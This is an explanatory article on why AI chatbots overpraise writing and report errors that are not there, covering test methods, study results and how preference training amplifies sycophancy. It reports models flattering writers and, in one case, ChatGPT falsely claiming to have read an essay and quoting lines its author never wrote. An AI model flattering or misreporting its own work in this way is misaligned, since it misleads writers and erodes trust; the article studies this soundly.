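# Unwarranted praise and invented errors in AI feedback on writing

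## What an AI reviewer does and the ways its feedback fails

A language model is a computer program that produces text by calculating which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people paste in an essay, a chapter or a cover letter and ask whether it is any good or what mistakes it contains. A language model is an *AI reviewer* when someone asks it to judge, criticise or correct a text it did not write.

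The feedback is often useful. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, deliberately damaged 1,300 stories and found that models' comments on them were specific and mostly accurate. But the models often missed a story's biggest problem and misjudged when to criticise and when to praise. Other tests have found that AI reviewers also report mistakes that are not there.

### How a draft becomes a review

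When a writer submits a draft, the software joins it to the request and splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes how the model then processes them. The model has several dozen layers, and each layer computes an internal state for every token. The state at one position can draw on the states at earlier positions but not later ones. The reply comes from the state at the last position, so anything the model has computed about the draft must reach that position to affect the feedback.

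The model then writes its reply one token at a time. The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, written as p(tᵢ | t₍<ᵢ₎) in Cacioli's *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026). Those earlier tokens include the reply's own opening. If a review begins "I found four errors", the rest has to follow from that sentence as well as from the draft, whether or not the draft has four errors. A human proofreader would normally find the errors before counting them. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, which leaves room for checking, but they produce that reasoning one token at a time too.

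Training shapes which replies a model is likely to give. The model first learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Developers then turn it into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Next, *preference training* moves the model towards the answers that human or model raters prefer. In one common version, the model is given two candidate answers and learns to favour the one raters preferred.

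### Five comments on one paragraph

Suppose a writer asks an AI reviewer to assess and proofread the following invented paragraph, whose only mistake is a misspelling in the last sentence.

> The library on Mill Street closed in March. My neighbour used to walk there every morning to read the newspapers, which she could not afford to buy. The council says that fewer people were using the building each year. Nobody who wrote to complain has recieved an answer.

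The review that comes back, also invented, has five comments.

| Comment in the review | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "A masterful and deeply moving piece." | Unwarranted praise | The paragraph is clear and plain. Nothing in it supports "masterful". |
| "In the third sentence, correct 'councill' to 'council'." | Invented error | "Councill" does not occur in the paragraph. |
| "Delete the unnecessary comma after 'newspapers'." | Overcorrection | The comma is correct. Without it, she read only those newspapers that she could not afford. |
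| "Change 'closed in March' to 'closed in March'." | Identical edit | The replacement is the same as the original. |
| "'Recieved' should be 'received'." | Correct report | The word is misspelt and the fix is right. |

*Unwarranted praise* is praise that the quality of the text does not support, or that the model would have given regardless of the text. A *spurious correction* is any reported error or proposed fix where nothing was wrong. The table includes three kinds. An *invented error* is a reported mistake in words or characters that the text does not contain. An *overcorrection* changes words in the text that were already correct. An *identical edit* is a proposed replacement that is the same as the original wording.

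The review reports four errors, but only one is real. Its *precision*, the share of reported errors that are real, is therefore 25%. Its *recall*, the share of real errors that it reports, is 100%, because it found the paragraph's only error. A writer who knew only the recall would think the review was excellent.

Praise is the hardest of these terms to define. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) define it as any positive evaluation of a user's attributes, performance or products. "I understand why you feel that way" is not praise because it evaluates nothing. They measure excess praise as the praise in the reply minus the praise the situation warrants. The warranted amount rises with the quality of the contribution and falls with the ability expected of the person, so "Great job" for a correct sum suits a five-year-old but is excessive for an engineer. By the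 same reasoning, if an eight-year-old had written the library paragraph, warm praise would be warranted, though probably still not "masterful".

Praise is not a fault in itself. In *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026), people who tried an AI feedback tool rated its balance of praise and criticism above its other qualities. The tool's designers had tried to avoid flattery by making each compliment specific and pairing it with a critique. AI companies say they have a similar standard. Anthropic has tested Claude for "praise proportional to the merit of ideas", according to a passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. Under OpenAI's guidelines, ChatGPT should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise", The Decoder reported in *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*.

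Overcorrection is also hard to separate from advice on style. *Comparing human and LLM proofreading in L2 writing* (2025) explains that traditional definitions restrict proofreading to errors of spelling and grammar. The study found that language models changed more of the vocabulary and sentence structure than human proofreaders did. Some writers want these changes. Suggesting a new wording for a sound sentence is a spurious correction only if the review presents it as fixing a mistake.

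### Form without the text

Unwarranted praise and spurious corrections both follow the form of a review more closely than they follow the text, though the first looks too kind and the second too strict. Reviews tend to open with a compliment and then list corrections, and a correction tends to quote some words and offer a replacement. All four bad comments on the library paragraph keep to this form but don't fit the paragraph itself.

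ANIAT's *Proofreading with ChatGPT* describes a milder case of the same problem in a real proofread, in which a blogger asked ChatGPT to list the typographical and grammatical mistakes in a post. Some finds were valuable, including transposed letters in an example and a semicolon that should have been a colon. But several headings named faults that the sentences beneath them did not have. Under "Missing article", no article was missing. ChatGPT also contradicted itself in two items but left them on the list of errors. Under "Comma splice or fragment", it said the sentence was grammatically fine, and in another item it reported an incorrect number and then explained that the number was correct.

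A chatbot can produce a review of a text it has not read. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) discusses the conversation in detail. Guinzburg sent a link to an essay, and ChatGPT called it "a stunning piece" without having retrieved it. However good the essay was, the praise was unwarranted because it could not have depended on what she wrote. When she later asked whether ChatGPT was actually reading her work, it replied that it was, "every word", and as proof quoted lines she had not written. Feedback that invents an error likewise attributes words to a text that does not contain them.

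Less dramatic feedback can also have little to do with the draft. For Denison University's *AI Feedback on Writing*, a writing instructor had students compare her own comments on an essay with AI feedback that she calls "generic, incomplete, and misleading". A generic comment would fit many other essays equally well.

Unwarranted praise fits the general idea of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to say what pleases the user rather than what is accurate, and preference training is a likely source of it. But researchers have mostly studied sycophancy as agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists measures as different as accepting false claims, siding with users in personal conflicts and supporting their political views. Vennemeyer and colleagues treat unwarranted praise as separate from agreement, since a reply can contradict a writer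 and still overpraise the writing.

Invented errors are harder to explain as flattery, since few writers enjoy hearing that a correct comma is wrong. But a person who asks for the errors in a text appears to assume that it has some, and a false correction supplies what the request seemed to expect. Language models often go along with false assumptions in questions. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), a GPT model rejected such assumptions 84% of the time, a Llama model 50% and a Mistral model 2%. Those models are now old, and the questions were not about proofreading.

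An experiment on proofreading partly supports this explanation. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six models 123 short passages by learners of English, in each of which a human annotator had found three to seven errors. Only the wording of the request varied. One version overstated the number of errors by two, and another understated it by two. The four GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors with the overstated number than with the understated one, while the counts from two Gemini models hardly changed. Telling the models that the text contained errors, without giving a number, shifted the average count by less than one error in every model compared with a neutral request. However, the neutral request already told the models to list every error, and every passage contained errors, so the experiment doesn't show how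 the same statement would affect feedback on an error-free text.

### Readiness to criticise and ability to discriminate

Yang also tried telling the models the true number of errors. Their agreement with the annotator's count then rose by an average of 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a score for making the right edits rose by only 0.04. The scales are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the models became better at reporting the expected number of errors without becoming much better at finding them.

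How readily a reviewer speaks up and how well it tells good writing from bad are different properties. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how observers pick out signals from noise, gives each its own measure. Let H be the share of faulty sentences that a reviewer flags, and F the share of sound sentences that it flags. With z standing for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas:

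d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The sensitivity d′ measures how well a reviewer tells faulty sentences from sound ones. The criterion c measures how reluctant the reviewer is to criticise, so a reviewer that criticises readily has a low or negative c. Three imaginary reviewers, each reading 100 faulty and 100 sound sentences, illustrate how the two measures can vary independently.

| Reviewer | Faulty sentences flagged | Sound sentences flagged | d′ | c |
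|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reticent | 50 | 10 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Harsh | 90 | 50 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Discerning | 90 | 10 | 2.56 | 0 |

The harsh reviewer catches 40 more faults than the reticent one and would seem more rigorous to most people, but it also makes 40 more false reports. Both classify 140 of the 200 sentences correctly and have identical discrimination, while the discerning reviewer does the job better than either.

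Real models show this pattern in other tasks. Dong and colleagues compared two models on deciding when to use a software tool. Their accuracy was similar (0.65 and 0.64), but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it most of the time, often needlessly. The researchers also made models readier to act by altering their internal activations and then training them on the results, without significantly changing their sensitivity. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and attached increasingly detailed accounts of how an assistant had arrived at each recommendation. In the most susceptible model, wrongful rejections of good recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. Detection of bad recommendations could hardly improve, because it had started at 99.3% across all five models.

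Two AI reviewers of research papers can have similar combined scores even though one finds more of the weaknesses that human reviewers found and the other has a larger share of criticisms that match theirs. *Beyond Rating* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the weaknesses named by AI reviewers with those named by human reviewers. GPT-5.2 had a recall of 0.42 and a precision of 0.19, while Gemini 3 Pro had 0.28 and 0.29. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.25 and 0.26. Precision here means agreement with at least one human reviewer, so a valid criticism that no human made lowers it. An AI reviewer's readiness to criticize can also vary with the kind of fault. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), every model named writing quality as a weakness less often than human reviewers did, by 5 to 12 percentage points.

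Sensitivity and criterion can shift together, as Cacioli found by raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. A model's internal states may also reflect a difference that its answers miss. Laubrock tested whether models could tell human-written from AI-written German texts. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states separated the texts well, while the models' own answers did not and often ranked them the wrong way round. Faults in a draft might likewise affect a model's internal states without appearing in its review, though Laubrock did not test that.

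To measure both properties in a proofreader, a tester needs text with errors in known places and text without errors. A *seeded error* is a mistake that the tester puts into a text on purpose. Revise's *Which LLM is the best proofreader?* uses seeded errors to compute a fix rate, the share of errors that a model finds and repairs correctly. This rate is close to recall and does not measure spurious corrections. Revise's *The best AI model for proofreading (we tested them all)* reports a low "bad-fix rate" of 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, but that rate counts only wrong repairs of seeded errors, not needless changes elsewhere in the document.

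Needless changes can be detected by giving the model *clean text*, which is text someone has checked and found free of errors. *M-GATE* (2026), a grammar benchmark, gives its contributors a simple way to make clean text, which is to correct the real error in a sentence and submit the sentence again. If the model still reports an error, the report is false. This also shows when a model flagged the original sentence for the wrong reason. With the library paragraph, the writer would correct "recieved" and ask for a second proofread.

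Praise can't be tested this way because, as *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) observes, sycophancy is hard to measure "when there is no right answer to violate". Even for corrections, the clean text has to be checked thoroughly. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), AI judges looked for factual errors in answers based on source documents, and people then examined 25 of the judges' apparent false alarms. In 22 of them, the judge had found a real error missing from the answer key. Two more came from mistakes in the key, and one remained unclear.

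## Unwarranted praise: how it is tested and what the tests find

There is no answer key for how much praise an essay deserves, but testers can find out what the praise depends on. One approach keeps the text the same and changes the accompanying information, such as who wrote the text, whether the user likes it or what kind of student handed it in. The praise should stay much the same. Another approach keeps the request the same and damages the text, which should reduce the praise. Testers also compare a model's comments with those of experienced teachers. These approaches catch different faults. For example, a reviewer that calls everything brilliant passes the first test, because its praise never changes, but fails the second.

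### One text, several introductions

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test that keeps the text the same and varies the request, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked five AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematical problems. Some requests added that the user really liked the text, really disliked it or had written it. GPT-4 then judged whether each comment was more positive than one on the same text without the addition. The assistants were more positive about texts that the user claimed to like or to have written, and less positive about texts that the user claimed to dislike. Two different levels of praise for the same poem can't both be right, but the test doesn't show which one the poem deserved.

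A poem is no better because the user likes it, so the user's liking shouldn't affect feedback, but it is less clear whether the author's identity should. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), whose title gives its main finding, cites a long-standing view in literary studies that a text's meaning depends partly on who readers think wrote it. On that view, a war poem by a soldier is not quite the same poem as the same words from a chatbot, and a critic may fairly judge them differently.

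Simply asking a model for its opinion can increase unwarranted praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues sent models short statements and answers, rather than essays, with and without the question "What do you think?" With the question, the share of replies containing excessive praise rose from 7.1% to 15.2% for GPT-5.4, from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen3 30B, and from 29.1% to 35.6% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Some increase is unsurprising, since a question about quality invites more evaluation of every sort. But that doesn't explain Claude's result, because Claude praised slightly less often overall when asked the question.

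### Labels for the student

A teacher who uses an AI feedback tool may give it information about the student along with the essay. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested the effect of such information on the feedback, using 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama models, all now old, for comments that would help the student revise. They submitted each essay once with no description of its author and then again with one sentence added, such as "The student is White" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class".

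The researchers then looked for words that appeared unusually often with one label. For each word they compared the odds of meeting it in two piles of feedback. If the word makes up a share p of the first pile and q of the second, the basic measure is

log [p / (1 − p)] − log [q / (1 − q)]

which is zero when the word is equally common in both. They steadied the estimates for rare words and kept only words with at least 30 occurrences and a statistically significant difference.

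Comments for students labelled Black used "great", "excellent", "powerful" and "polished" more often than comments on the same essays labelled White, and used "unclear", "evidence" and "grammar" less often. "Love" and "wonderful" were typical of feedback to girls, while "explain", "example" and "data" were more common in feedback to boys. Overall, students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled received more praise and less constructive criticism than their counterparts. But not every label that suggested weakness led to more praise. Students whose label said "does not meet academic standards" received short, disapproving comments, mostly about mechanical errors, while those whose label said "exceeds academic standards" received compliments.

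The word lists are better evidence that the feedback changed than of how much it changed. The 20 words most typical of the Black label made up about 1.0% of the counted words when the request had no label, and about 2.9% with that label. Part of that rise is expected, because the researchers selected those words for being more common with the label. Tan and colleagues also report that the labels often had about ten times the effect of the student's real characteristics or of the essay's own features, but the choice of words biases that comparison too. Names alone, such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily, had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit labels.

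Expected ability, by contrast, should affect praise under Vennemeyer and colleagues' definition. They varied it by giving their imaginary users different occupations and histories. On questions of mathematics, chemistry and economics, Claude praised 67.7% of the users with the lowest expected ability and about 51% of those with the highest, while GPT-5.4 praised between 55.4% and 60.0% at every level. Expected ability made little difference to any model in moral reasoning or in judging supposedly profound statements, which are both closer to essay writing than chemistry is.

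### Damaged stories

In a test with damaged text, the tester knows which version is worse. Rashkin and colleagues began with 326 short stories and made three damaged copies of each. For one copy, they used software to translate the story into German and back ten times, which left odd words and confused pronouns. For another, they swapped two neighbouring sentences, and for the third they deleted one. Eight models gave feedback on all four versions. In every request, the researchers told the model to write "The text is perfect as-is" if it found no problems, so a model that wrote this about a damaged story was giving unwarranted praise.

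Rashkin and colleagues published how often each model gave this verdict and how often the story was intact when it did. Because one story in four was intact overall, those figures imply roughly the following rates.

| Model | Intact stories called perfect | Damaged stories called perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomz 176B | 26% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 40% | 20% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15% | 4% |

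Bloomz, an early open model, called damaged stories perfect exactly as often as intact ones, so its verdicts did not help tell them apart. GPT-3.5 did little better. Gemini 1.5 Pro approved far fewer damaged stories than GPT-4 did, but it approved intact ones almost as rarely. If every verdict other than "perfect" counts as reporting a fault, the sensitivity d′ is about 0.6 for both models, while the criterion c is about −0.5 for GPT-4 and −1.4 for Gemini, so the models differed mostly in how readily they criticised. These values are rough because an intact story can still deserve criticism, though it should deserve less than its damaged copies.

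People then judged a sample of 1,920 pieces of feedback, with three people to each piece. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement with the verdict "perfect" averaged 0.58 for intact stories and between 0.30 and 0.42 for the damaged ones. They also disagreed with one another about whether a story was good enough to leave alone. Their Krippendorff's alpha on this question was only 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

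When the models did criticise, their suggestions were usually sensible, though often about something minor. GPT-4 scored 0.83 for suggestions that would improve the story, 0.76 for addressing the story's biggest problem and 0.59 for repairing the planted damage. All the models together repaired the damage from repeated translation more often (0.58) than a missing sentence (0.37). A missing sentence is harder to notice than a clumsy phrase because the reader has to work out what the story needs. A writer whose argument lacks a step may therefore get praise for the flow and advice on word choice, but no mention of the gap.

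This test detects only blanket approval. A review that calls a broken story "masterful" and then suggests a better title would pass. *What is Good?* (2026) uses a finer test, in which models score literary passages before and after one feature is made worse. Scores fell sharply when structure was damaged (2.8 points) or voice was lost (2.3 points), but simpler vocabulary lowered them by only 0.41 points, plus or minus 0.46. The reasons the models gave for a rating did not always match what changed it, so a model that praises a writer's rich vocabulary may have rated the passage highly for another reason.

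### Unfinished notes and nonsense

In 2025 a blogger tried an informal version of the damage test on GPT-5. The blogger gave it notes for an unfinished essay, with a proper opening paragraph followed by repetitions, unexplained links and paragraphs that did not connect. When asked for an opinion, GPT-5 called the notes "thought-provoking" and "a compelling, intelligent essay". It mentioned rough transitions, but not that the piece failed to make its point. When the blogger asked for harsh critique, GPT-5 gave a better answer, which described the text as resembling someone's unfinished notes and lacking a coherent argument.

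The blogger then made both requests about a finished post that seemed good enough to publish. The ordinary request again produced praise around a little criticism, somewhat milder than before. The harsh request made the tone negative for this essay too, and some of the new criticism contradicted the first review. The blogger thought most of it was wrong, though some points were valid. The tone seems to have depended more on the request than on the essay. However, the test covered only two texts, and the blogger both wrote and judged them. The blogger recognised that a proper test would need essays that human reviewers had already rated, and suggested asking a model to rank two essays rather than score one.

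Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how OpenAI's models rate text as it becomes nonsense. Malay Mail's *‘Ripe for exploitation’* (2026), an AFP report, describes how he asked models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate short passages out of ten for literary quality. He started with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera, then gradually added words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. The most extreme versions were close to meaningless, with phrases like "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The models rated them highly and consistently preferred nonsense, even with their reasoning features switched on.

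Heilig's work had not been peer reviewed when AFP reported it, and he tested only OpenAI's models. After he publicly described a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspected that someone at OpenAI had adjusted the chatbot to recognise them. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who took no part in the research, was not sure that people differ much from the models. Still, he thought the effect left processes with little human oversight open to exploitation, such as journals' use of language models to review submissions.

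Vennemeyer and colleagues found something similar in a second company's model. They used statements that sound deep but mean little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said that one of these, "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance," had "a poetic, contemplative quality". Human annotators judged the praise excessive in 26.2% of GPT-5.4's replies to such statements and 25.0% of Claude's. The figures were 49.6% and 29.6% for moral reasoning, and 0% and 3.8% for economics questions, where an answer is simply right or wrong.

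The same experiments suggest that praise varying too little is a bigger problem than there being too much of it. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted exchanges into ten groups by how much praise each warranted under their formula. The warranted amount rose about 200-fold from the lowest group to the highest (0.04 to 8.12), while GPT-5.4's actual praise rose only about fourfold (0.43 to 1.87). GPT-5.4 therefore gave the lowest group roughly ten times the praise it warranted and the highest group less than a quarter. The exact ratios depend on the formula, but all four models they tested showed the same narrow range.

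Models can give unwarranted praise even when they have no writer to please. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model and human judges rated stories by people and by AI with no indication of who had written them. The model gave every AI-written story a perfect score for originality, value, creativity and several other qualities, while human judges scored the stories quite differently. This suggests that people who draft with one chatbot and ask another for an opinion could be misled.

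### Teachers' comments as the yardstick

Drafts damaged on purpose for a test have rather different weaknesses from real drafts. *FOXGLOVE* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback from four models and 14 trained writing instructors on 69 argumentative essays by American twelfth-graders. The instructors wrote 696 comments. The models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open models Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-Next 80B, wrote 1,644 under the same instructions. Each detailed comment addressed particular sentences and one part of the argument, such as a claim or the evidence for it. The instructors and models also ranked their three most urgent comments on each essay and wrote one overall comment.

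Two other instructors rated 105 of the comments without knowing who or what had written them. For comments on particular sentences, the models scored higher than the instructors on six of seven qualities. The largest gap was in specificity, at 1.85 points on a five-point scale. But the models' comments averaged 87 words and the instructors' 38, and Liu and colleagues estimate that the gap in specificity would shrink to 0.45 points for comments of equal length. The long comments also required roughly a college graduate's reading level, and students may skim them.

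The models did worse than the instructors only on tone, averaging 3.17 against 3.35 for comments on particular sentences and 3.20 against 3.95 for overall comments. One would not expect these lower scores if the models were flattering students. However, the instructions organised all feedback around the parts of an argument, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may leave little room for encouragement and praise. The result shows that models can produce solid criticism when the task allows little else, but it does not measure how much unwarranted praise they add when a student simply asks for an opinion.

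*FOXGLOVE* also shows that expert comments are an imprecise standard for judging a model's feedback. When two instructors commented on the same essay, their comments touched the same sentences in 17.0% of pairs, compared with 18.0% for an instructor and a model. If a model passes over a sentence that one instructor criticised, another instructor might have done the same. The models differed more clearly from instructors in how much they marked. GPT-5.2 and Claude attached comments to over 80% of each essay, while instructors averaged 42.8%.

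A teacher who knows the students can notice things that such comparisons miss. In 2024 a writing teacher at the University of Southern California described in Inside Higher Ed how several chatbots had reviewed students' papers after the teacher had commented on them. The chatbots gave much the same advice whatever the quality of the paper, and asked for more examples in papers that needed none. In one essay the paragraphs did not support the thesis, but no chatbot pointed this out until the teacher told it that there was a problem of that kind. This was an informal trial of old models, and it concerns criticism more than praise. Like indiscriminate praise, though, advice that does not vary with quality gives students no information about how good their papers are.

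### Why "authentic" and "dry humour" are hard to check

The blogger who tested GPT-5 had become suspicious after using ChatGPT as a spell checker. Once ChatGPT ran out of errors to report, it complimented the blogger's authenticity and dry humour. Praise for style often uses such words. GPT-5 wrote that the unfinished notes explored their subject "powerfully" and balanced "irony and sincerity well". "Powerful" was also one of the words that distinguished feedback to students labelled Black.

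A writer can check "received" in a dictionary, but no reference work can confirm that a text is "authentic". Calling a text authentic means that it matches what its author really thinks or feels, and the model has only the text. "Powerful" describes an effect on readers, and a draft usually has no readers yet. "Dry humour" is hard to verify because dry jokes look like plain statements. Almost any flat sentence could be one, and a writer who did not intend a joke may still like being credited with it.

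Such words can also present a fault as a virtue. GPT-5 correctly noticed that the blogger's notes were fragmented but wrongly praised them for it, writing that the "fragmented, blog-like flow suits the style". The notes were fragmented because nobody had finished them, and a reader who had seen only the feedback could not have known this.

Vennemeyer and colleagues' figures fit this account. They sorted praise by what it was for, and the most common kind credited the user with insight, meaning originality, nuance, sophistication or depth. Depending on the model, such praise appeared in 19.5% to 44.0% of replies, and excessive praise of this kind in 17.2% to 43.0%. Praise for achievement, such as completing a task successfully, was much more reliable, and the user could have checked it. It appeared in 13.0% to 22.9% of replies but was excessive in only 4.2% to 5.0%.

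Asking a second model whether praise is fair is of limited help. Vennemeyer and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 pairs of person and reply, with the full context, and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. Their statistic is the chance that a randomly chosen excessive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 reached 0.700. The researchers' own formula reached 0.919, or 0.843 when tested against the judgements of two schoolteachers, which were not used to develop it. The teachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance.

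### Encouragement and information

Teachers have good reasons to praise imperfect work. Vennemeyer and colleagues review psychological research which finds that praise can increase motivation and persistence, and which links praise for how someone worked to greater persistence. Praise for what someone is, such as "You are brilliant", tends to work less well because it can tie a person's sense of worth to continued success. The research also finds that praise helps when the recipient believes it is deserved. Tan (2026), in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, accepts that a teacher who knows a student well might reasonably lead with encouragement. She objects that the models apply one pattern to everyone with the same label, whereas a teacher decides case by case. This may overestimate teachers, since *Marked Pedagogies* cites research in which they also overpraised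 minority students and held back criticism. But a teacher can at least find out that an approach isn't working for a particular child.

Encouragement need not say anything about the text. "Keep going, first drafts are hard" makes no claim about the draft's quality, so it can't mislead the writer about that. "This is masterful" does make a claim, and its value as information depends on how often the reviewer would have said the same of worse writing. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

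odds that the text is good, given the praise = odds beforehand × P(praise | good) / P(praise | bad)

If a reviewer praises good and bad texts equally often, the writer learns nothing from the praise. In the experiment with damaged stories, the chance that a story was intact was 25% before any feedback. A verdict of "perfect" from Bloomz left it at 25%, and one from GPT-3.5 raised it to 29%. The same verdict from GPT-4 raised it to 40%, so the story was still more likely to be damaged than intact.

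Praise is more informative when it could easily have been false. In the paragraph about the library on Mill Street, a teacher might say that the clause about the newspapers explains why the closure mattered to the neighbour. That praise would be false if the writer had left out that the neighbour could not afford to buy them. "Masterful and deeply moving" would be no more or less accurate without the clause.

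## Why language models praise writing

Two stages of training can each lead a chatbot to compliment essays without anyone programming it to. In the first, the model learns to imitate human writing, including feedback that often opens with a compliment. Later, in preference training, people compare the model's answers, and praise is rewarded if those people tend to like it. The evidence that preference training is a cause is stronger, but most of it comes from tasks other than judging a draft.

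### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose a model writes two reviews of the same weak short story. Both advise the writer to cut the second scene, but one begins "This is a wonderful piece" and the other "The story stops before anything has changed". A rater, who has perhaps only skimmed the story, has to pick the better review, and the friendlier opening makes a good impression. If enough raters react this way, the warm review wins somewhat more than half of these comparisons.

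Raters can't judge every reply that a model produces during training. Developers therefore use the raters' choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives each reply a score. The most common formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores of two replies to the chance that a rater prefers the first:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here r is the score. Two reviews with equal scores are equally likely to win the vote, and a wider gap makes the higher-scoring review more likely to win. If the warm review wins 60% of the time, its score must be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The formula uses only the result of the vote, so votes for accuracy and votes for pleasantness count the same.

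The developers then train the original model to produce replies with high scores, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal outcome of this process (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a form of preference training). The new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the score:

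new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

The number β sets how much weight training gives the score relative to the model's earlier behaviour. With a score gap of 0.41, training multiplies the odds of a warm review by 1.5 when β is 1, by 1.5² when β is 2, and so on.

The table below applies the formula to an invented model. Before preference training, this model writes a glowing review for 20% of weak drafts and 50% of good ones. Raters prefer the glowing review 60% of the time, whatever the quality of the draft.

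| β | Weak drafts with a glowing review | Good drafts with a glowing review | Good rate ÷ weak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 27% | 60% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 65% | 88% | 1.35 |
| 10 | 94% | 98% | 1.05 |

By the last row, training has turned a 60–40 preference into near-universal praise, from which a writer learns almost nothing. Yet the model still discriminates between drafts as well as it did before, since the odds of a glowing review are four times as high for a good draft as for a weak one in every row. This is one way training could produce the narrow range of praise that Vennemeyer and colleagues measured in GPT-5.4 and three other models. The example is simplified. Real raters probably favour glowing reviews more when the draft is good, real training only approximates the formula, and the values of β are illustrative.

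Raters can prefer the flattering reply most of the time without causing this drift. Shapira and colleagues show that, when training is light, whether flattery becomes more or less common depends on the log-odds that raters prefer the flattering reply, averaged over all pairs of replies. One pair in which the flattering reply loses heavily can therefore outweigh many that it wins narrowly. Suppose flattering reviews get 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, because that review praises a plot twist the story doesn't contain. The log-odds for the nine wins add up to about 3.65 and the log-odds for the loss are about −4.60, so the average is negative and training would make flattery rarer.

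A reply with a wrong sum can lose a comparison that badly, but a reply that calls the writing "masterful" rarely will, because a rater can't prove the word false. That would help explain why annotators often found excessive praise in GPT-5.4's replies on moral reasoning but never in those on economics. This is an inference from the formula, though, and those tests were not designed to check it.

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's answer. For each question, they collected 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed with the user had the higher average score.

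The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, the chosen reply endorsed the mistake more often on questions where agreeing replies scored higher, and less often on the others. However, the experiment used questions with right answers and measured agreement with errors, not praise.

### Why raters might choose the kinder review

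Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might prefer a reply that agrees with the user. The reply may feel more supportive, or the rater may share the user's mistaken belief. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the request also rates the answer. They offer this only as a conjecture, but it seems particularly relevant to feedback on writing, because a writer who believes a chapter is finished will enjoy a review that says so and also think it is accurate.

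According to research that Vennemeyer and colleagues review, praise from a computer affects people's mood and trust even when they recognise it as insincere. Users also tend not to suspect an AI system of praising them for strategic reasons, though they might suspect a salesman of doing so.

The largest body of evidence that people like affirmation from chatbots comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers first compared 11 models with people who had answered similar requests for personal advice. The models affirmed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than the people did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where members judge whether someone behaved badly. When the forum had decided against the person, the models still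 took that person's side in 51% of cases on average.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dilemma and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own, over eight turns, with a model set up to either endorse or criticise what they had done. Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, or about 0.5 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the affirming models more and were more inclined to use them again. Some called these models "objective" or "honest". The affirming replies also made people more certain that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

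One of the experiments also varied the reply's tone, from warm and human-like to neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to the quality ratings. If the same holds for writing, raters reward a favourable verdict more than a friendly manner, and they would still rate a courteous review that calls a story unfinished below one that calls it finished.

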